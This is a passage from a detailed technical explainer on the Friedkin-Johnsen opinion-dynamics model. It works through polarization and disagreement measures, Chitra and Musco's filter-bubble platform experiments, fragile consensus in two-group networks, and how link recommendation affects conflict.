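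Extra tie weight never increases the index, so the index has no such turning point. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis therefore fix the total tie weight and ask how to distribute it to minimize the index. They prove that the index is a convex function of the tie weights, so a computer improving the network step by step cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Weighting P and D equally is a modelling choice, and someone who worries mainly about polarization could reasonably prefer a network with a higher index.

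### The ceiling on polarization

D and I cannot be negative when ties are friendly, so the identity implies that settled opinions are never more spread out than innate ones. Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021) prove this in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* using the eigenvalues of L, which are never negative, so averaging cannot enlarge any pattern of opinions. P reaches this limit only if everyone expresses their innate opinion, which requires that no tie connects people whose innate opinions differ. In their simulations, networks that broke up into like-minded clusters came close to the limit.

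In the unit-weight form, a filter bubble removes the moderating influence of other people. If a platform cuts the tie between A and B, A's opinion returns to 1, the opinion A would have held alone, and does not become more extreme than that. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis motivate their work with the worry that like-minded users form clusters with "strong and extreme opinions". The model can produce such clusters only if the members' innate opinions were already extreme.

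The ceiling also helps interpret results that report polarization as a multiple of its earlier value. Cutting the tie of weight 2 in the two-person example multiplies P by 25, because the tie had been holding P at 4 per cent of the innate spread. A hundredfold increase is possible only if P started at no more than 1 per cent of that spread.

In the susceptibility form, P can exceed the innate spread. Suppose one fully stubborn person in a group of ten has innate opinion 1 and everyone else has 0. Four of the others have susceptibility 1 and listen only to that person, while the remaining five are fully stubborn. The four followers move to 1, which leaves five people at each opinion and raises P from 0.9 to 2.5. P rises because four more people now hold opinion 1, even though nobody's opinion is more extreme than the first person's was at the start.

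Biondi and colleagues show that the same can happen on a real network of 1,519 Facebook users. With everyone's susceptibility set to 0.8, P fell by about 110 when innate opinions were random, but rose by about 60 when they were chosen to exploit the most influential users. They also prove that the unit-weight form with mutual ties never increases P, whatever the innate opinions, so a study that uses this form cannot find this kind of polarization.

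### What the sums leave out

All three sums grow with the size of the network. Two separate copies of the chain, treated as one network, have twice the P, D and I of a single chain, even though each person's opinions and ties are the same. To compare networks of different sizes, one can divide P by the number of people and D by the total tie weight.

P also cannot distinguish two camps from a broad spread of views. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) compares six people spaced evenly from −1 to 1 with three people at −0.5 and three at 0.5. P is 2.8 for the even spread and 1.5 for the two camps. Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which is high when opinions form two clusters, is 0.58 for the spread and 1 for the camps. But the coefficient does not depend on the distance between the camps, so it would also be 1 for camps at −0.01 and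 0.01. Under DeGroot's averaging, a measure of this kind can rise while everyone moves towards agreement. Its proponents see this as an advantage, because people perceive growing division even where evidence of growing differences in opinion is weaker.

The Esteban-Ray measure takes both distance and grouping into account. It starts from the average distance between two randomly drawn people, which is 0.78 for the even spread and 0.5 for the two camps. It then gives more weight to people who share their exact opinion with many others. Starnini and colleagues explain that this weighting separates polarization from inequality. If the weight is the share of people who hold the same opinion, the values become 0.13 for the even spread and 0.25 for the two camps, so the two camps count as more polarized.

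The word "polarization" covers other quantities too. Biondi and colleagues sort the measures used with the Friedkin-Johnsen model into four classes:

| Class | What is added up |
|---|---|
| Local | Squared differences between neighbours, as in D |
| Dispersion | Squared distances from the average, as in P, or squared differences between all pairs |
| Absolute | Squared opinions, that is, squared distances from neutrality |
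| Total | Opinions without their signs |

Adding up the squared differences between all pairs always gives P times the number of people, so it adds no information beyond P. The absolute and total measures can be at their maximum when P is 0, as happens when everyone holds opinion 1. A reported rise in either measure may therefore mean that a group has united around an extreme position.

Survey researchers also measure polarization by the spread of opinions, but they have to choose an issue. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, measured the spread of political attitudes on five dimensions among 2.13 million people in 155 countries. Iraq is at the 15th percentile for division over social issues and at the 88th for division over democratic commitment. Within countries, the median correlation between people's social and economic positions is 0.01. Knowing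 P for one issue therefore gives little information about how divided the same people are on another.

None of the three sums measures hostility. Two friends who disagree politely add as much to D as two enemies with the same gap in opinion and the same tie weight. On a platform, a heavy tie may consist of insults, but in the standard model it pulls the two users' opinions together. In a study of a Dutch cultural controversy on Twitter, Keuchenius and co-authors separated negative from positive interactions and concluded that conflict, rather than isolation, is central to polarization. For networks with hostile ties, Zhou and colleagues replace D with two quantities, disagreement with friends and agreement with opponents.

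The upper limit on P and the value of I both depend on innate opinions, which nobody observes directly. In *Quantifying and Minimizing Risk of Conflict in Social Networks*, Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie (2018) therefore calculate the average and worst-case conflict over all possible sets of innate opinions. They found that editing a network to improve the average case often does not improve the worst case.

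Chitra and Musco instead estimate expressed opinions from posts on Reddit and Twitter, then calculate innate opinions from them with s = (I + L)z. This calculation greatly magnifies small differences between people and their contacts. People in their Reddit network have about 32 ties on average. If someone with 32 ties of weight 1 expresses 0.3 while their contacts average 0.2, the formula gives an innate opinion of 0.3 + 32 × 0.1 = 3.5, on a scale that ends at 1. Chitra and Musco move such values back to the end of the scale, so the spread of innate opinions, which limits polarization in their experiments, is a rough estimate.

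## A platform that shows people what they agree with

Chitra and Musco call the platform in their model the "network administrator". To keep users engaged, it changes the weights of ties so that people hear more from those who agree with them.

The users and the platform take turns:

1. The users influence each other on the current network until their opinions settle.
2. The platform treats those expressed opinions as fixed and chooses the tie weights that make disagreement, D, as small as possible.
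3. Opinions settle again on the new network, the platform adjusts the weights again, and the cycle repeats.

Innate opinions stay the same throughout. The platform changes the weights based only on the opinions people currently express, without accounting for how those opinions will shift as a result.

### Two limits on the platform

If the platform could choose any weights, it would set them all to zero, since D counts only differences across ties. Chitra and Musco therefore require each person's total tie weight to stay the same, so to show Ann more of Ben's posts, the platform has to show her less of someone else's. They reason that lower totals would mean people spending less time on the network, which no platform would choose. In the unit-weight form, this limit also keeps each person's susceptibility fixed, so any change in polarization comes from whom people hear.

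With that limit alone, the platform could still replace all of a person's contacts with people who share their opinion. The second limit keeps the new weight matrix W close to the original one, W₀:

‖W − W₀‖ ≤ ε ‖W₀‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, and the modeller chooses ε. If ε is 0, the platform cannot change anything. Each round's network is compared with the original, so small changes cannot add up to a large one over many rounds.

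### One round among four people

Suppose Ann and Ben have innate opinion 1, Cara and Dan have innate opinion −1, and everyone has a tie of weight 1 to everyone else. Their opinions settle at 0.2 and −0.2. If ε is 0.71, the platform's best option is to halve the four ties between the camps and double the two ties within them, which leaves everyone's total weight at 3.

| | Opinions | P | D | I | D + I | P + D |
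|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium | ±0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| New weights, old opinions | ±0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2.56 | 2.88 | 0.48 |
| New equilibrium | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Disagreement halves at first, as the platform intended. But the weaker ties between the camps pull their opinions together less, so the opinions move apart and disagreement ends up higher than before the platform intervened. The platform then makes no further changes, because the camps are the same and its current weights are still the best response to them.

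A platform that looked ahead could reduce disagreement further by doing the opposite. Suppose it removed the ties within the camps and raised each tie between them to 1.5, which also uses an ε of 0.71. Opinions would settle at about ±0.14, disagreement would fall to 0.49, and polarization would halve to 0.08. These four people therefore move apart because the platform tries to reduce disagreement one step at a time, not because of that aim alone.

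### Why polarization plus disagreement rises

Chitra and Musco's informal argument for a rise in polarization fails because it applies the identity P + 2D + I = s′s to opinions that have not settled. A sound argument starts from the fact that, on any given network, users settle on the opinions that minimize D + I. The identity does hold at those opinions, and with s centred it gives

lowest possible D + I = s′s − (P + D).

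When the platform changes the weights, D falls and I stays the same, because nobody's opinion has moved yet. The users then move to the opinions that minimize D + I on the new network, so the sum cannot rise. D + I is therefore lower at the new equilibrium than at the old one. Since s′s never changes, P + D must be higher by the same amount, which is 0.53 in the example.

In every round in which the platform finds an improvement, it thus raises the index that Musco and colleagues wanted to minimize. If settled disagreement ends lower than it started, polarization must have risen by more than disagreement fell. If disagreement ends higher, as it does for the four people, the argument does not determine whether polarization rises or falls.

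D + I also explains why the process converges. Neither the platform nor the users ever raise it, and it cannot go below zero, so the decreases must shrink toward zero. Chitra and Musco cite general results on alternating procedures to show that the process approaches a stationary point of D + I, meaning a state that small adjustments no longer improve. Some other combination of weights and opinions may have a lower D + I, although in their tests the procedure found better solutions than two established optimization methods did. They also state that the platform always has exactly one best choice of weights, which is too strong because, for instance, D is zero whatever the weights are when everyone expresses the same opinion.

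### The Twitter and Reddit experiments

Chitra and Musco then ran the model on two networks that Abir De and co-authors had collected.

| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 548 | 556 |
| Ties | 3,638 | 8,969 |
| Average ties per person | 13 | 32 |
| Meaning of a tie | The users interacted during the debate over the 2013 Delhi elections | Both users posted in at least two of the same forums, apart from the politics forum |
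| Polarization at ε = 0.5 | Up about 60-fold | Up about 700-fold |
| Disagreement | Fell | Rose for ε below 0.7 |

Everyone in the Reddit network had posted in the politics forum. A tie between two users means that they share interests, and they may never have read each other's posts, but the experiment assumes that tied users influence each other.

The opinions are estimates too. Chitra and Musco used sentiment-analysis scores, which rate the tone of a text, and averaged each user's scores over several posts. They treated these averages as settled opinions and calculated innate opinions from them. They then moved out-of-range values to the ends of the scale, so the innate opinions no longer reproduce the opinions measured in the posts. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2023) notes that Musco and colleagues generated the opinions for the Reddit network.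 The people and activity records in the two networks are therefore real, but the opinions and the strength of influence come largely from modelling choices.

The rise in disagreement on Reddit surprised Chitra and Musco, since the platform's only task was to reduce it. The four-person example shows how this can happen. When strong ties hold opinions close together, weakening some of those ties lets opinions spread apart, and the wider gaps can raise disagreement by more than the lower weights reduce it. Disagreement falls below its starting level only when the platform can weaken those ties much further. Chitra and Musco's charts show disagreement rising by roughly 400 per cent at its peak on Reddit and falling by up to about 60 per cent on Twitter.

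Later summaries tend to omit this difference. The 2021 review *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* reports that polarization rises surprisingly fast while disagreement shrinks, and treats this as further evidence of a trade-off between the two. That fits the Twitter results, but on Reddit both rose over most of the range of ε.

All these results are from the 2019 paper, which preceded the conference version, *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (Chitra and Musco, 2020). The 2019 paper's introduction also gives a rise in polarization of more than 40-fold when the platform changes 40 per cent of the tie weight, and Chitra and Musco's slides from that year highlight rises of 200-fold for Reddit and 30-fold for Twitter. Polarization climbs steeply with ε, so these multiples are hard to interpret without the corresponding values of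 ε.

### What ε measures

The introduction's phrase "40 per cent of the tie weight" is misleading, because ε compares squared changes with squared weights. A few large changes therefore use up more of the allowance than many small ones that move the same total weight. In the four-person example, the platform moves 2 of the network's 6 units of weight, or 33 per cent, but ε is 0.71.

The share of weight moved is smaller than ε, and the gap depends on how the platform spreads its changes. In a large network where each person has only a few ties, all of weight 1, the platform reaches an ε of 0.5 if it replaces one tie in eight with an equally strong tie to someone new, which moves 12.5 per cent of the weight. It also reaches 0.5 if it strengthens half of the ties by 50 per cent and weakens the other half by the same amount, which moves 25 per cent. For the same ε, it can move almost 50 per cent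 by nearly halving every tie and spreading the freed weight thinly over strangers.

Chitra and Musco suggest that users might not notice the platform's changes. That is plausible when ε is small. But they report the 60-fold and 700-fold rises at ε = 0.5, where the platform could be replacing an eighth of everyone's contacts or halving the strength of every friendship.

### How large a 700-fold rise is

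In the unit-weight form of the model, polarization cannot exceed the spread of innate opinions. The 700-fold rise on Reddit therefore implies that social influence in the model had already removed more than 99.8 per cent of that spread before the platform acted. The 60-fold rise on Twitter implies that it had removed more than 98 per cent.

*Towards Consensus* gives starting polarizations of 0.1664 for Twitter and 0.0053 for Reddit, using networks built from the same data. That study may have scaled or reconstructed opinions differently, so its values are only a rough guide to Chitra and Musco's experiments. If they apply, a 60-fold rise takes Twitter to about 10 and a 700-fold rise takes Reddit to about 3.7. The maximum polarization for 556 people on a scale from −1 to 1 is 556. A typical Reddit user's distance from the average opinion would grow from 0.003 to 0.08, which most people would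 still call agreement. Chitra and Musco describe Twitter as the more resilient network, but on these figures it would end up more polarized than Reddit.

The starting values are low partly because of how the model weighs ties against innate opinions. A Reddit user with 32 ties of weight 1 gives their own innate opinion only 3 per cent of the total weight. The data don't establish that one shared pair of forums should count as much as a person's own convictions, and this choice greatly affects the multiples. If every tie in the example of the four people had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, their opinions would start at ±0.71, and the same proportional changes by the platform would multiply polarization by 1.4 instead of 2.8.

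Chitra and Musco also report smaller increases in a synthetic network that they use as an illustration. Polarization in that network rose by 180 per cent when the platform changed 20 per cent of the weight, and by 260 per cent when it changed 30 per cent.

They conclude in their slides that "our model confirms the filter bubble phenomenon", but the experiments support a narrower claim. If people average opinions as the model assumes, and a platform minimizes disagreement step by step, then a network close to consensus can lose much of that closeness in relative terms. The experiments do not test whether people and platforms behave this way.

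### A penalty on concentrated weights

Chitra and Musco propose a remedy that changes the platform's objective. Instead of minimizing D alone, the platform minimizes

D + γ‖W‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each person's total weight is fixed, so the penalty is lowest when that weight is spread evenly. Ten units of weight on a single tie contribute 100 to the sum of squares, while one unit on each of ten ties contributes 10. The slides liken the effect to a news feed that shows a random story from a random friend.

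With γ at 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4 per cent and disagreement by at most 5 per cent in both networks, however large ε was. Applying the same penalty to the four people shows why raising ε can stop having an effect. The platform lowers the ties between the camps only from 1 to 0.92 and raises the ties within them to 1.15. It then stops, because concentrating the ties further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced disagreement. These changes require an ε of only 0.11, although 0.71 is permitted. Polarization rises from 0.16 to 0.18 and disagreement from 0.64 to 0.67.

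*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that the penalty limits the filter bubble while barely affecting disagreement. This is true compared with a network where the platform does nothing, but the platform is meant to reduce disagreement, and with the penalty it slightly increases it. On Twitter, the penalty also prevents a reduction of up to 60 per cent. The penalty clearly serves the platform's goal only on Reddit, and only for ε below 0.7, because there the platform raises disagreement more without the penalty than with it.

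The remedy therefore works mostly by switching personalization off. How completely it does so depends on how far apart people already are. Suppose the platform divides 2 units of weight between two of a user's contacts, one of whom agrees with the user exactly, and suppose we ignore the limits on the contacts' own totals. Without the penalty, the platform would give everything to the contact who agrees. With γ at 0.2, the division depends on the other contact's distance from the user:

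| Distance of the other contact's opinion | Weight for the contact who agrees | Weight for the other contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.025 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.2 nearly eliminates personalization in a network close to consensus, like the two in the experiments, but it does little to protect contact between people at opposite ends of the scale. A platform whose users are more divided would need a stronger penalty to get the same effect.

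The penalty also affects ties that have nothing to do with opinions. It applies to the weights themselves rather than to the platform's changes to them, so it favours an even feed over the one users started with. Someone who talks to a sister ten times as often as to a former colleague would see less of the sister and more of the colleague, even if all three agree about politics. Users might well dislike that, but the model leaves this out because it measures their satisfaction only by disagreement. In the slides, disagreement is described as the platform's "bottom line", but a company could not work out from a 5 per cent rise in D how much engagement or revenue it would lose.

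## Why consensus between two groups can depend on a few ties

Both networks in the platform experiments started close to consensus. To explain why such a consensus might break so easily, Chitra and Musco used the stochastic block model, a standard way to generate random networks with communities. Their version has two groups of n people. Two people in the same group have a tie with probability p, and two people in different groups have one with probability q, which is usually smaller. Every tie has weight 1. Everyone in one group has innate opinion 1, and everyone in the other has −1.

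### From an average network to random ones

The calculation is easiest for the average network, in which every pair within a group has a tie of weight p and every pair across groups has one of weight q. All members of a group are then in the same position, so one group settles at some opinion x and the other at −x. In the unit-weight form's equilibrium equation, a person's own group adds nothing, since its members share the same opinion. The n people in the other group are each 2x away, with weight q, so

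x + 2nqx = 1, which gives x = 1/(2nq + 1).

All 2n people are at distance x from the average opinion, which is 0. Hence

P = 2n/(2nq + 1)².

The product nq is the average number of cross-group ties per person. Disagreement comes only from the n²q units of tie weight between the groups, so D = 4n²q/(2nq + 1)², as Bhalla and colleagues also derive. For 1,000 people in two groups of 500, the formulas give:

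| Cross-group ties per person | Opinions | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 2.3 | 45 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 8.3 | 83 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 111 | 222 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 250 | 250 |
| 0 | ±1 | 1,000 | 0 |

When people have many cross-group ties, halving the number of those ties nearly quadruples polarization. Disagreement also rises as ties are removed, until only half a cross-group tie per person is left. It then falls, reaching zero when none remain.

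Chitra and Musco prove that P in a random network stays within constant factors of the formula 2n/(2nq + 1)². With probability 97 per cent, P is between C and C′ times the formula's value, where C and C′ are the same for all networks that meet the theorem's conditions. These conditions are that q lies between 1/n and p, that p is greater than c log⁴n/n for some constant c, and that n is large enough.

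The Laplacian of the average network multiplies the vector that assigns +1 to one group and −1 to the other by 2nq, its second-smallest eigenvalue. Randomness in the ties can shift an eigenvalue by some multiple of √(pn log n), which could exceed 2nq when there are few ties between the groups. Chitra and Musco therefore bound the random network's second-smallest eigenvalue separately, partly by counting the ties between the groups, and show that it stays between nq/2 and 4nq. A standard result then implies that the corresponding eigenvector still largely follows the division into two groups.

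The constants in the proof are loose enough that, for 1,000 people with 10 cross-group ties each, the bounds allow polarization P to be anywhere from 0.3 to 42. With 5 ties each, the range is 1.1 to 122. These ranges overlap, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that halving the ties raises polarization.

The condition on p is also stricter than it looks. If c is 1, it requires almost 1,500 in-group ties per person in a group of 500, which is impossible, and about 36,000 in a group of a million. Chitra and Musco write that people in real networks typically have more connections than the condition requires, but that depends on c, which they don't specify.

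In simulations, the formula is more accurate than the theorem guarantees. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with simulated networks of 1,000 people with an average of 25 ties each, scaling it to allow for less extreme innate opinions. It closely matched the simulated polarization even as the ties changed over time.

### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco say a network is in "fragile consensus" if its polarization is low but would rise rapidly if a small fraction of the network's ties, all of them between the groups, disappeared. Suppose each person has 90 ties within their group and 10 to the other group. Removing nine of each person's cross-group ties takes away 9 per cent of their contacts and multiplies P by 49, from 2.3 to 111.

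They add that polarization can be significantly higher even when the new q is close to the old one. With 9 cross-group ties per person instead of 10, P rises by 22 per cent, but opinions move only from ±0.048 to ±0.053. Most of the absolute increase in P comes from losing the last cross-group tie per person, which adds 889. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, because it requires an average of at least one such tie per person.

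A little contact is enough to keep two groups' opinions close together. In the model, one cross-group tie per person removes 89 per cent of the innate spread. Bhalla and colleagues found that polarization stays well below its maximum if a small share of people's ties, such as those to relatives or co-workers, is permanent. If 5 per cent of 25 ties are permanent and half of those happen to cross the divide, each person keeps about 0.6 cross-group ties, which by the formula holds P to about 20 per cent of the innate spread.

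In the formula, losing the same cross-group ties raises polarization by the same amount whether a platform ranks the other side's posts lower, users unfollow each other after an argument, or an influence campaign provokes the two sides into blocking each other. The actor doesn't have to pick particular ties, because deleting cross-group ties at random lowers q just as well. Chitra and Musco say that their analysis can also be applied to advertisers and propaganda. This theorem applies to propaganda that breaks off contact between the groups, but not to an advertiser who only adds a message, because that leaves q unchanged.

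### Why ties within the groups drop out

The formula for P does not contain p, so polarization is the same whether people have 20 in-group ties or 200. Chitra and Musco call this "highly counterintuitive" because they would expect more in-group ties to reduce polarization. It seems more natural to expect an increase, since each person would then hear mostly from their own side.

Adding up the equilibrium equations of everyone in the +1 group cancels the in-group ties, just as summing over the whole network cancels all ties. Only the cross-group ties can therefore move the group's average away from 1. If everyone is close to their own group's average, m or −m, each of these ties spans a gap of 2m. With e cross-group ties, m = 1/(1 + 2e/n). In the example with 10 ties per person, e is about 5,000 and usually varies by less than 3 per cent from one random network to another, which changes P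 by only about 5 per cent.

Adding in-group ties still matters when a group has too few to spread outside influence among its members. Suppose half the members of each group have two cross-group ties each, the other half have none, and nobody has in-group ties. The people with ties settle at ±0.2 and the rest stay at ±1, so P is 520. If dense in-group ties keep each group's opinions close together, the same number of cross-group ties gives a P of 111. Once a group is well connected internally, more in-group ties have almost no effect.

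But this cancellation depends on the assumption that people become less stubborn as they gain ties. In the unit-weight form, a person with 90 in-group and 10 cross-group ties has stubbornness 1/101. If their in-group ties increase to 190, the other side's share of their ties falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but their stubbornness also falls, to 1/201. They hear proportionally less from the other side but are more easily persuaded by what they hear, and the two effects cancel exactly.

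### The same groups with fixed susceptibility

In the susceptibility form, suppose everyone has susceptibility a, however many ties they have, and divides their attention equally among those ties. In a large average network, the share p/(p + q) goes to their own group, at x, and the share q/(p + q) to the other group, at −x. What they hear therefore averages rx, where r = (p − q)/(p + q). The update rule gives

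x = (1 − a) + a r x, so x = (1 − a)/(1 − ar) and P = 2n x².

With a = 0.9 and p = 9q, r is 0.8 and the two groups settle at opinions of ±0.36. For 1,000 people, polarization P is then about 128. Halving q with p fixed raises r to 0.895 and roughly doubles P, to about 264. In the unit-weight form with 10 cross-group ties per person, halving those ties multiplies P by 3.6. Consensus is therefore less fragile in the a = 0.9 case than in the unit-weight form, but it is also much weaker to begin with.

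| Susceptibility | P when p = 9q | P after halving q | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 694 | 819 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.9 | 128 | 264 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 3.3-fold |

At a susceptibility of 0.99, the result is close to that of the unit-weight form, in which someone with 100 ties has a susceptibility of almost exactly 0.99. In either form, therefore, extreme fragility occurs only when people put almost no weight on their own innate opinions.

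The forms differ more sharply when in-group ties change. If a stays at 0.9, P rises from 128 to 277 when everyone gains in-group ties until p = 19q, even though nobody loses a contact in the other group. A platform could therefore divide the groups just by recommending like-minded friends. In the unit-weight form, the same recommendations would not change P.

Thinning all ties equally reverses the pattern. In the susceptibility form, r and P stay the same. In the unit-weight form, cutting cross-group ties from 10 to 5 raises P from 2.3 to 8.3, regardless of any change in the in-group ties.

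In models with fixed susceptibility too, final opinions on a random network approach those on its average network. Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024), in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, prove a bound on the distance between the two sets of opinions. If everyone has the same stubbornness and a similar expected number of ties, and that number grows faster than log n, the bound goes to zero as the network grows. The bound is very loose for small networks, as they acknowledge.

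Andreou and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on non-sparse networks with community structure*, study a related model with one-way ties and a fixed weight on neighbours. They need only that the average number of ties grows without limit, however slowly. In that limit, opinions depend on the share of attention each group gives to the others, but not on the density of the network.

### Which form suits a heavy user of social media

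In the unit-weight form, people with hundreds of contacts have almost no stubbornness. By contrast, *Consensus, Cohesion and Connectivity* (2016) reports susceptibilities of 0.3 to 0.5 from experiments, and notes that each contact has less influence on a person who has more contacts. With a susceptibility of 0.5, the two groups in the example would be far from consensus even before anyone cut a tie.

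Experiments that vary the number of sources are more informative. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), 216 people estimated quantities such as the number of marbles in a jar. They then saw between 1 and 11 estimates from others, or the average of those estimates, and could revise their own. The unit-weight form, which gives each source weight 1, predicts that the weight on others rises from 0.5 for one estimate to 0.92 for eleven.

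The actual weight people gave to others' estimates levelled off once they saw about three to five of them. Among answers that changed, the weight rose from 0.41 towards 0.55 when people saw an average, and from 0.32 towards 0.45 when they saw a sorted list. With an unsorted list, the weight barely changed. In a second experiment, reported in *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), the number of randomly chosen estimates again made little difference. People gave others less weight when the estimates they saw disagreed with one another.

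The participants revised factual guesses only once and had no reason to feel loyal to a side, so the exact weights may not carry over to politics. The levelling off is still good evidence against a rule in which each additional contact makes a person more persuadable at the same rate. A heavy user already has far more than five contacts and cannot read everything they post. The susceptibility form is therefore more plausible for such a user, with a value of a that researchers estimate rather than derive from the number of friends. Hours of use might still raise a, even if the number of friends does not.

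*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) adds a news source to the network and scales its weight with each person's ties, so that its share of influence is the same for everyone. Scaling the weight of the innate opinion in the same way would keep susceptibility from rising with the number of friends.

To decide between the forms, researchers need repeated measurements of people's opinions, their friends' opinions and their number of ties. Kozitsin (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, collected roughly this kind of data for a large sample of users, estimating their opinions from the information sources they subscribed to. Users whose opinions were further from their friends' generally shifted more, although they were relatively unlikely to shift towards their friends when the distance was very small or very large.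 Splitting such data by number of friends would show whether users with more friends shift more at the same distance.

*The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (2024) computes a susceptibility score for each user and tests whether users' friends score higher than the users do. The unit-weight form of the model predicts that friends will score higher on average, because people's friends tend to have more ties than they do. But that pattern could also arise if persuadable people make more friends.

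An experiment would avoid this problem. A platform could take many separate communities and, in a random half of them, show people more posts from their own side without reducing what they see from the other. The gap between the two sides should stay the same if the unit-weight form is right and widen if susceptibility is fixed.

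## Recommending new contacts

Platforms also change networks by suggesting people to befriend or follow. In the unit-weight form of the model, a new tie between any two people never raises the sum of polarization and disagreement, P + D. Wang and Kleinberg call this surprising because Pariser attributes division to recommendations. Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021) had already proved the result in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*.

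The result follows from the fact that people settle on the opinions that minimize D + I, and that P + D equals the innate spread minus this minimum. A new tie adds a term to D that is zero or positive whatever people express. The minimum therefore cannot fall, and P + D cannot rise. For a new tie of weight 1 between i and j, the exact change in P + D is

−(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + r).

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two people's opinions before the tie is added. The number r is how much the gap between their settled opinions would change if i's innate opinion rose by 1 and j's fell by 1. It is larger when the network connects the two people only loosely.

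To derive the formula, call the gap g before the tie and h after it. The tie has the same effect as lowering i's innate opinion by h and raising j's by h, which narrows the gap by rh. So h = g − rh, or h = g/(1 + r). The sum of each person's innate opinion times their expressed opinion, which equals P + D, falls by g × h.

Suppose the platform introduces A to C in the chain of A, B and C. Their opinions are 5/8 and 1/8, so the gap is 1/2. The influence table gives r = 5/8 + 5/8 − 2 × 1/8 = 1. P + D therefore falls by (1/2)²/(1 + r) = 1/8, from 7/24 to 4/24. The three opinions settle at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which lowers polarization from 0.135 to 0.042 and disagreement from 0.156 to 0.125.

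### Which ties help most

Wang and Kleinberg conclude that the best new tie connects two people who express very different opinions but are close in the network. The difference in opinion matters much more than closeness. Doubling the difference quadruples the reduction, whereas closeness can change it by a factor of three at most, because r is always between 0 and 2. For two people with ten ties each, r is at most 1/3, so closeness hardly matters.

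A platform that doesn't know people's opinions can look for new ties that reduce polarization plus disagreement (P + D) on average over random innate opinions. Wang and Kleinberg simulated two dense clusters of 100 people, joined by two small bridging groups. New ties inside a cluster reduced P + D the least, while ties between the clusters reduced it more, especially when both people already knew someone in the better-connected bridging group.

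Adding a tie can increase polarization on its own. *Towards Consensus* illustrates this with three people, here called Eva, Finn and Gus, whose innate opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1. At first only Eva and Gus have a tie, so they settle at 0.333 and 0.667 while Finn stays at 0.4. If Eva and Finn then become friends, she rises to 0.35 and he falls to 0.375. Eva's rise also lifts Gus to 0.675. Finn and Gus both end up further from the average, and P grows from 0.062 to 0.065. P + D still falls, because Eva and Gus are now closer together.

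### A test of 13 algorithms

The ties that reduce division may not be the ones users want. To see how far the two differ, Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 ways of recommending ties on the Reddit and Twitter networks that Chitra and Musco had used. Seven rank pairs of people by closeness in the network, for example by how many friends they share. Five learn from the existing ties, four of them with neural networks designed for graphs. The last only minimizes P + D, without regard to what users want.

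Each test removed 100 real ties and mixed them with between 100 and 1,000 pairs of users who had never had a tie. Each algorithm then distributed 100 units of weight among all these pairs. Only weight on the removed ties counted, on the assumption that users would reject the other suggestions. The score, called conflict awareness, is the reduction in P + D divided by the largest reduction possible with the same weight.

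On Reddit, one of the neural networks scored 0.95 when real and false ties were equally common, while the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two people's friends, mostly scored below 0.2. Most scores fell as the share of false ties grew. The algorithm that only minimized P + D was the worst at finding real ties, but it usually had the highest score because the few it found were very effective.

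Wang and Kleinberg conclude that some, but not all, of the more accurate algorithms also reduce conflict more, and that recommendations for engagement may provoke less conflict than people think. Their test favours this conclusion in two ways. Weight on a false tie has no effect, so accuracy automatically improves the score. New ties also can't raise P + D, so no algorithm could have increased conflict.

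### Who bears the stress

Wang and Kleinberg's paradox about stress applies here too: introducing A to C raises D + I, their measure of stress, from 0.375 to 0.5. The individual penalties in Bindel and colleagues' game, which count each disagreement for both people, show who pays:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A meets C | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.531 |
| After A meets C | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

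A and C, whom the platform introduced, are both worse off. B is better off, because A's opinion has moved closer to B's and C now agrees with B. If people really feel such penalties, A and C have a reason to end their friendship, even though the friendship reduces both polarization and disagreement. Wang and Kleinberg do not resolve this paradox.

### Adding ties and moving them

Chitra and Musco's platform raised P + D because it had to keep each person's total tie weight fixed, so it could strengthen one tie only by weakening others. Bhalla and colleagues calculate that removing a tie of weight 1 raises P + D by g²/(1 − r), where g is the gap across the tie and r is calculated while the tie still exists.

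They also prove that replacing one tie with another always raises P + D if the gap across the old tie is more than about 1.3 times the gap across the new one. In a well-connected network, the old gap only needs to be slightly larger. In the earlier example of three people and a single tie, moving the tie from a disagreeing pair to the agreeing pair doubles P + D.

The effect of a friend suggestion therefore depends on whether the new friend takes attention from existing ones. In the unit-weight form, attention to friends can always grow at the expense of a person's innate opinion. With fixed susceptibility, a new friend always takes a share of attention from the others. This is why adding like-minded friends more than doubled polarization in the earlier example of two groups, although nobody lost a contact on the other side. Someone who reads a feed for half an hour a day, however many accounts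 they follow, is closer to the fixed-susceptibility case.

### When users drop ties and platforms replace them

Bhalla and colleagues simulate a network in which users remove ties and a platform suggests new ones. Every tie has weight 1, and innate opinions are random, so at first they have nothing to do with who knows whom. Each step has three parts:

1. Opinions settle on the current network.
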